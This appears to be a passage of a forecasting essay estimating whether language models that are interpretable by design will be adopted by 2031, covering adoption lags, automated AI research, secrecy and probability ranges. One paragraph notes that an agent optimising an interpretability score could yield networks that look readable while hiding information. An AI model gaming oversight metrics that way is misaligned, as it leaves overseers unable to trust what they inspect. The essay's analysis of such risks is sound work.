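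*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses METR's finding that no visible bottleneck would stop further acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are also quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

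Adoption lags should shrink, though by less than these figures suggest. When one organisation was first to use another's modification in a frontier model, the median lag was 19 months. If half of that was research, and research now goes twice as fast, the lag falls to about 14 months. The other half, which includes waiting for the next big training run, depends on chips and schedules. Faster research also speeds up adoption more than it makes adoption likelier. Testing concept modules at scale depends on someone wanting to pay for it, rather than on someone finding the time.

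The success rate per proposal may well fall. If AI agents produce ten times as many proposals, and each new frontier model still has room for only a few changes, the share that succeeds would drop to about a tenth of its current level. The 12 percent figure would then be far too high, even if developers were changing their architectures more often.

Automated research also favours goals that a computer can score. An agent can measure a model's loss or speed thousands of times without human help, so it is well suited to searching for layers that perform better and need less compute. Interpretability is harder to score. Circuit size and concept contribution can both be measured automatically, but a network can score well on concept contribution while its labelled concepts carry hidden information. An agent that optimised such a score would probably find networks that look readable but may not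 be.

A better test could reverse this. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working autonomously, found fixes for all ten categories of alignment failure it tackled, without making the models less capable. Each category had public benchmarks. With a reliable test for leakage, agents could search for readable designs in the same way. They would also make it much cheaper to write the GPU code and train the matched comparison models that small groups can't afford. At present this is the most plausible way for an interpretable design to overcome its cost, though the same agents would also be improving probes and ordinary transformers.

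Developers may keep some future adoptions of new architectures secret, and a forecast about documented models has to allow for that. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. A company would want to withhold a new architecture for the same reason.

### Three events by the end of 2031

"Deployment" could mean several things with very different probabilities. These estimates cover the five years to the end of 2031.

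| Event | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A documented frontier model includes at least one component that its developer chose for interpretability | 5% to 30% |
| A frontier developer's flagship model is interpretable throughout | 0.2% to 2% |
| An organisation other than the inventors uses a language model that is interpretable by design in a specialised or regulated product | 50% to 80% |

The first range is based on the 2 to 13 percent estimate for a single concept module. With four such designs and a 25 percent chance of a willing developer, the formula for shared failure gives 8 to 24 percent. The range in the table is wider because the 25 percent is very uncertain. New laws or a public failure of monitoring could raise that chance considerably, while good probes or secrecy could lower it. Neither a probe that a developer trains afterwards nor a layer that happens to be readable counts as a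 component here.

Most of the probability of a fully interpretable flagship model comes from designs that don't exist yet, and weight-sparse transformers contribute almost nothing. Lindy's Law gives a 36 percent chance of a successor to the transformer within five years. None of the 17 adopted designs owed its adoption to interpretability, so Laplace's rule gives a 5 percent chance that the next one will. Multiplying the two gives about 2 percent. This is closer to an upper bound than a best guess, because the successor would also have to reach a flagship model before the end of 2031, and a design chosen partly for interpretability might still be only partly interpretable.

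The third event does not depend on a frontier developer. A single documented customer in finance or medicine would be enough, and Guide Labs already sells a platform and has a model, Steerling, that is small enough for many organisations to run. The main reason for doubt is that Steerling scored well below comparable models. A regulated business may never look for an alternative if it can satisfy its regulator with a stronger model and an explanation produced afterwards.
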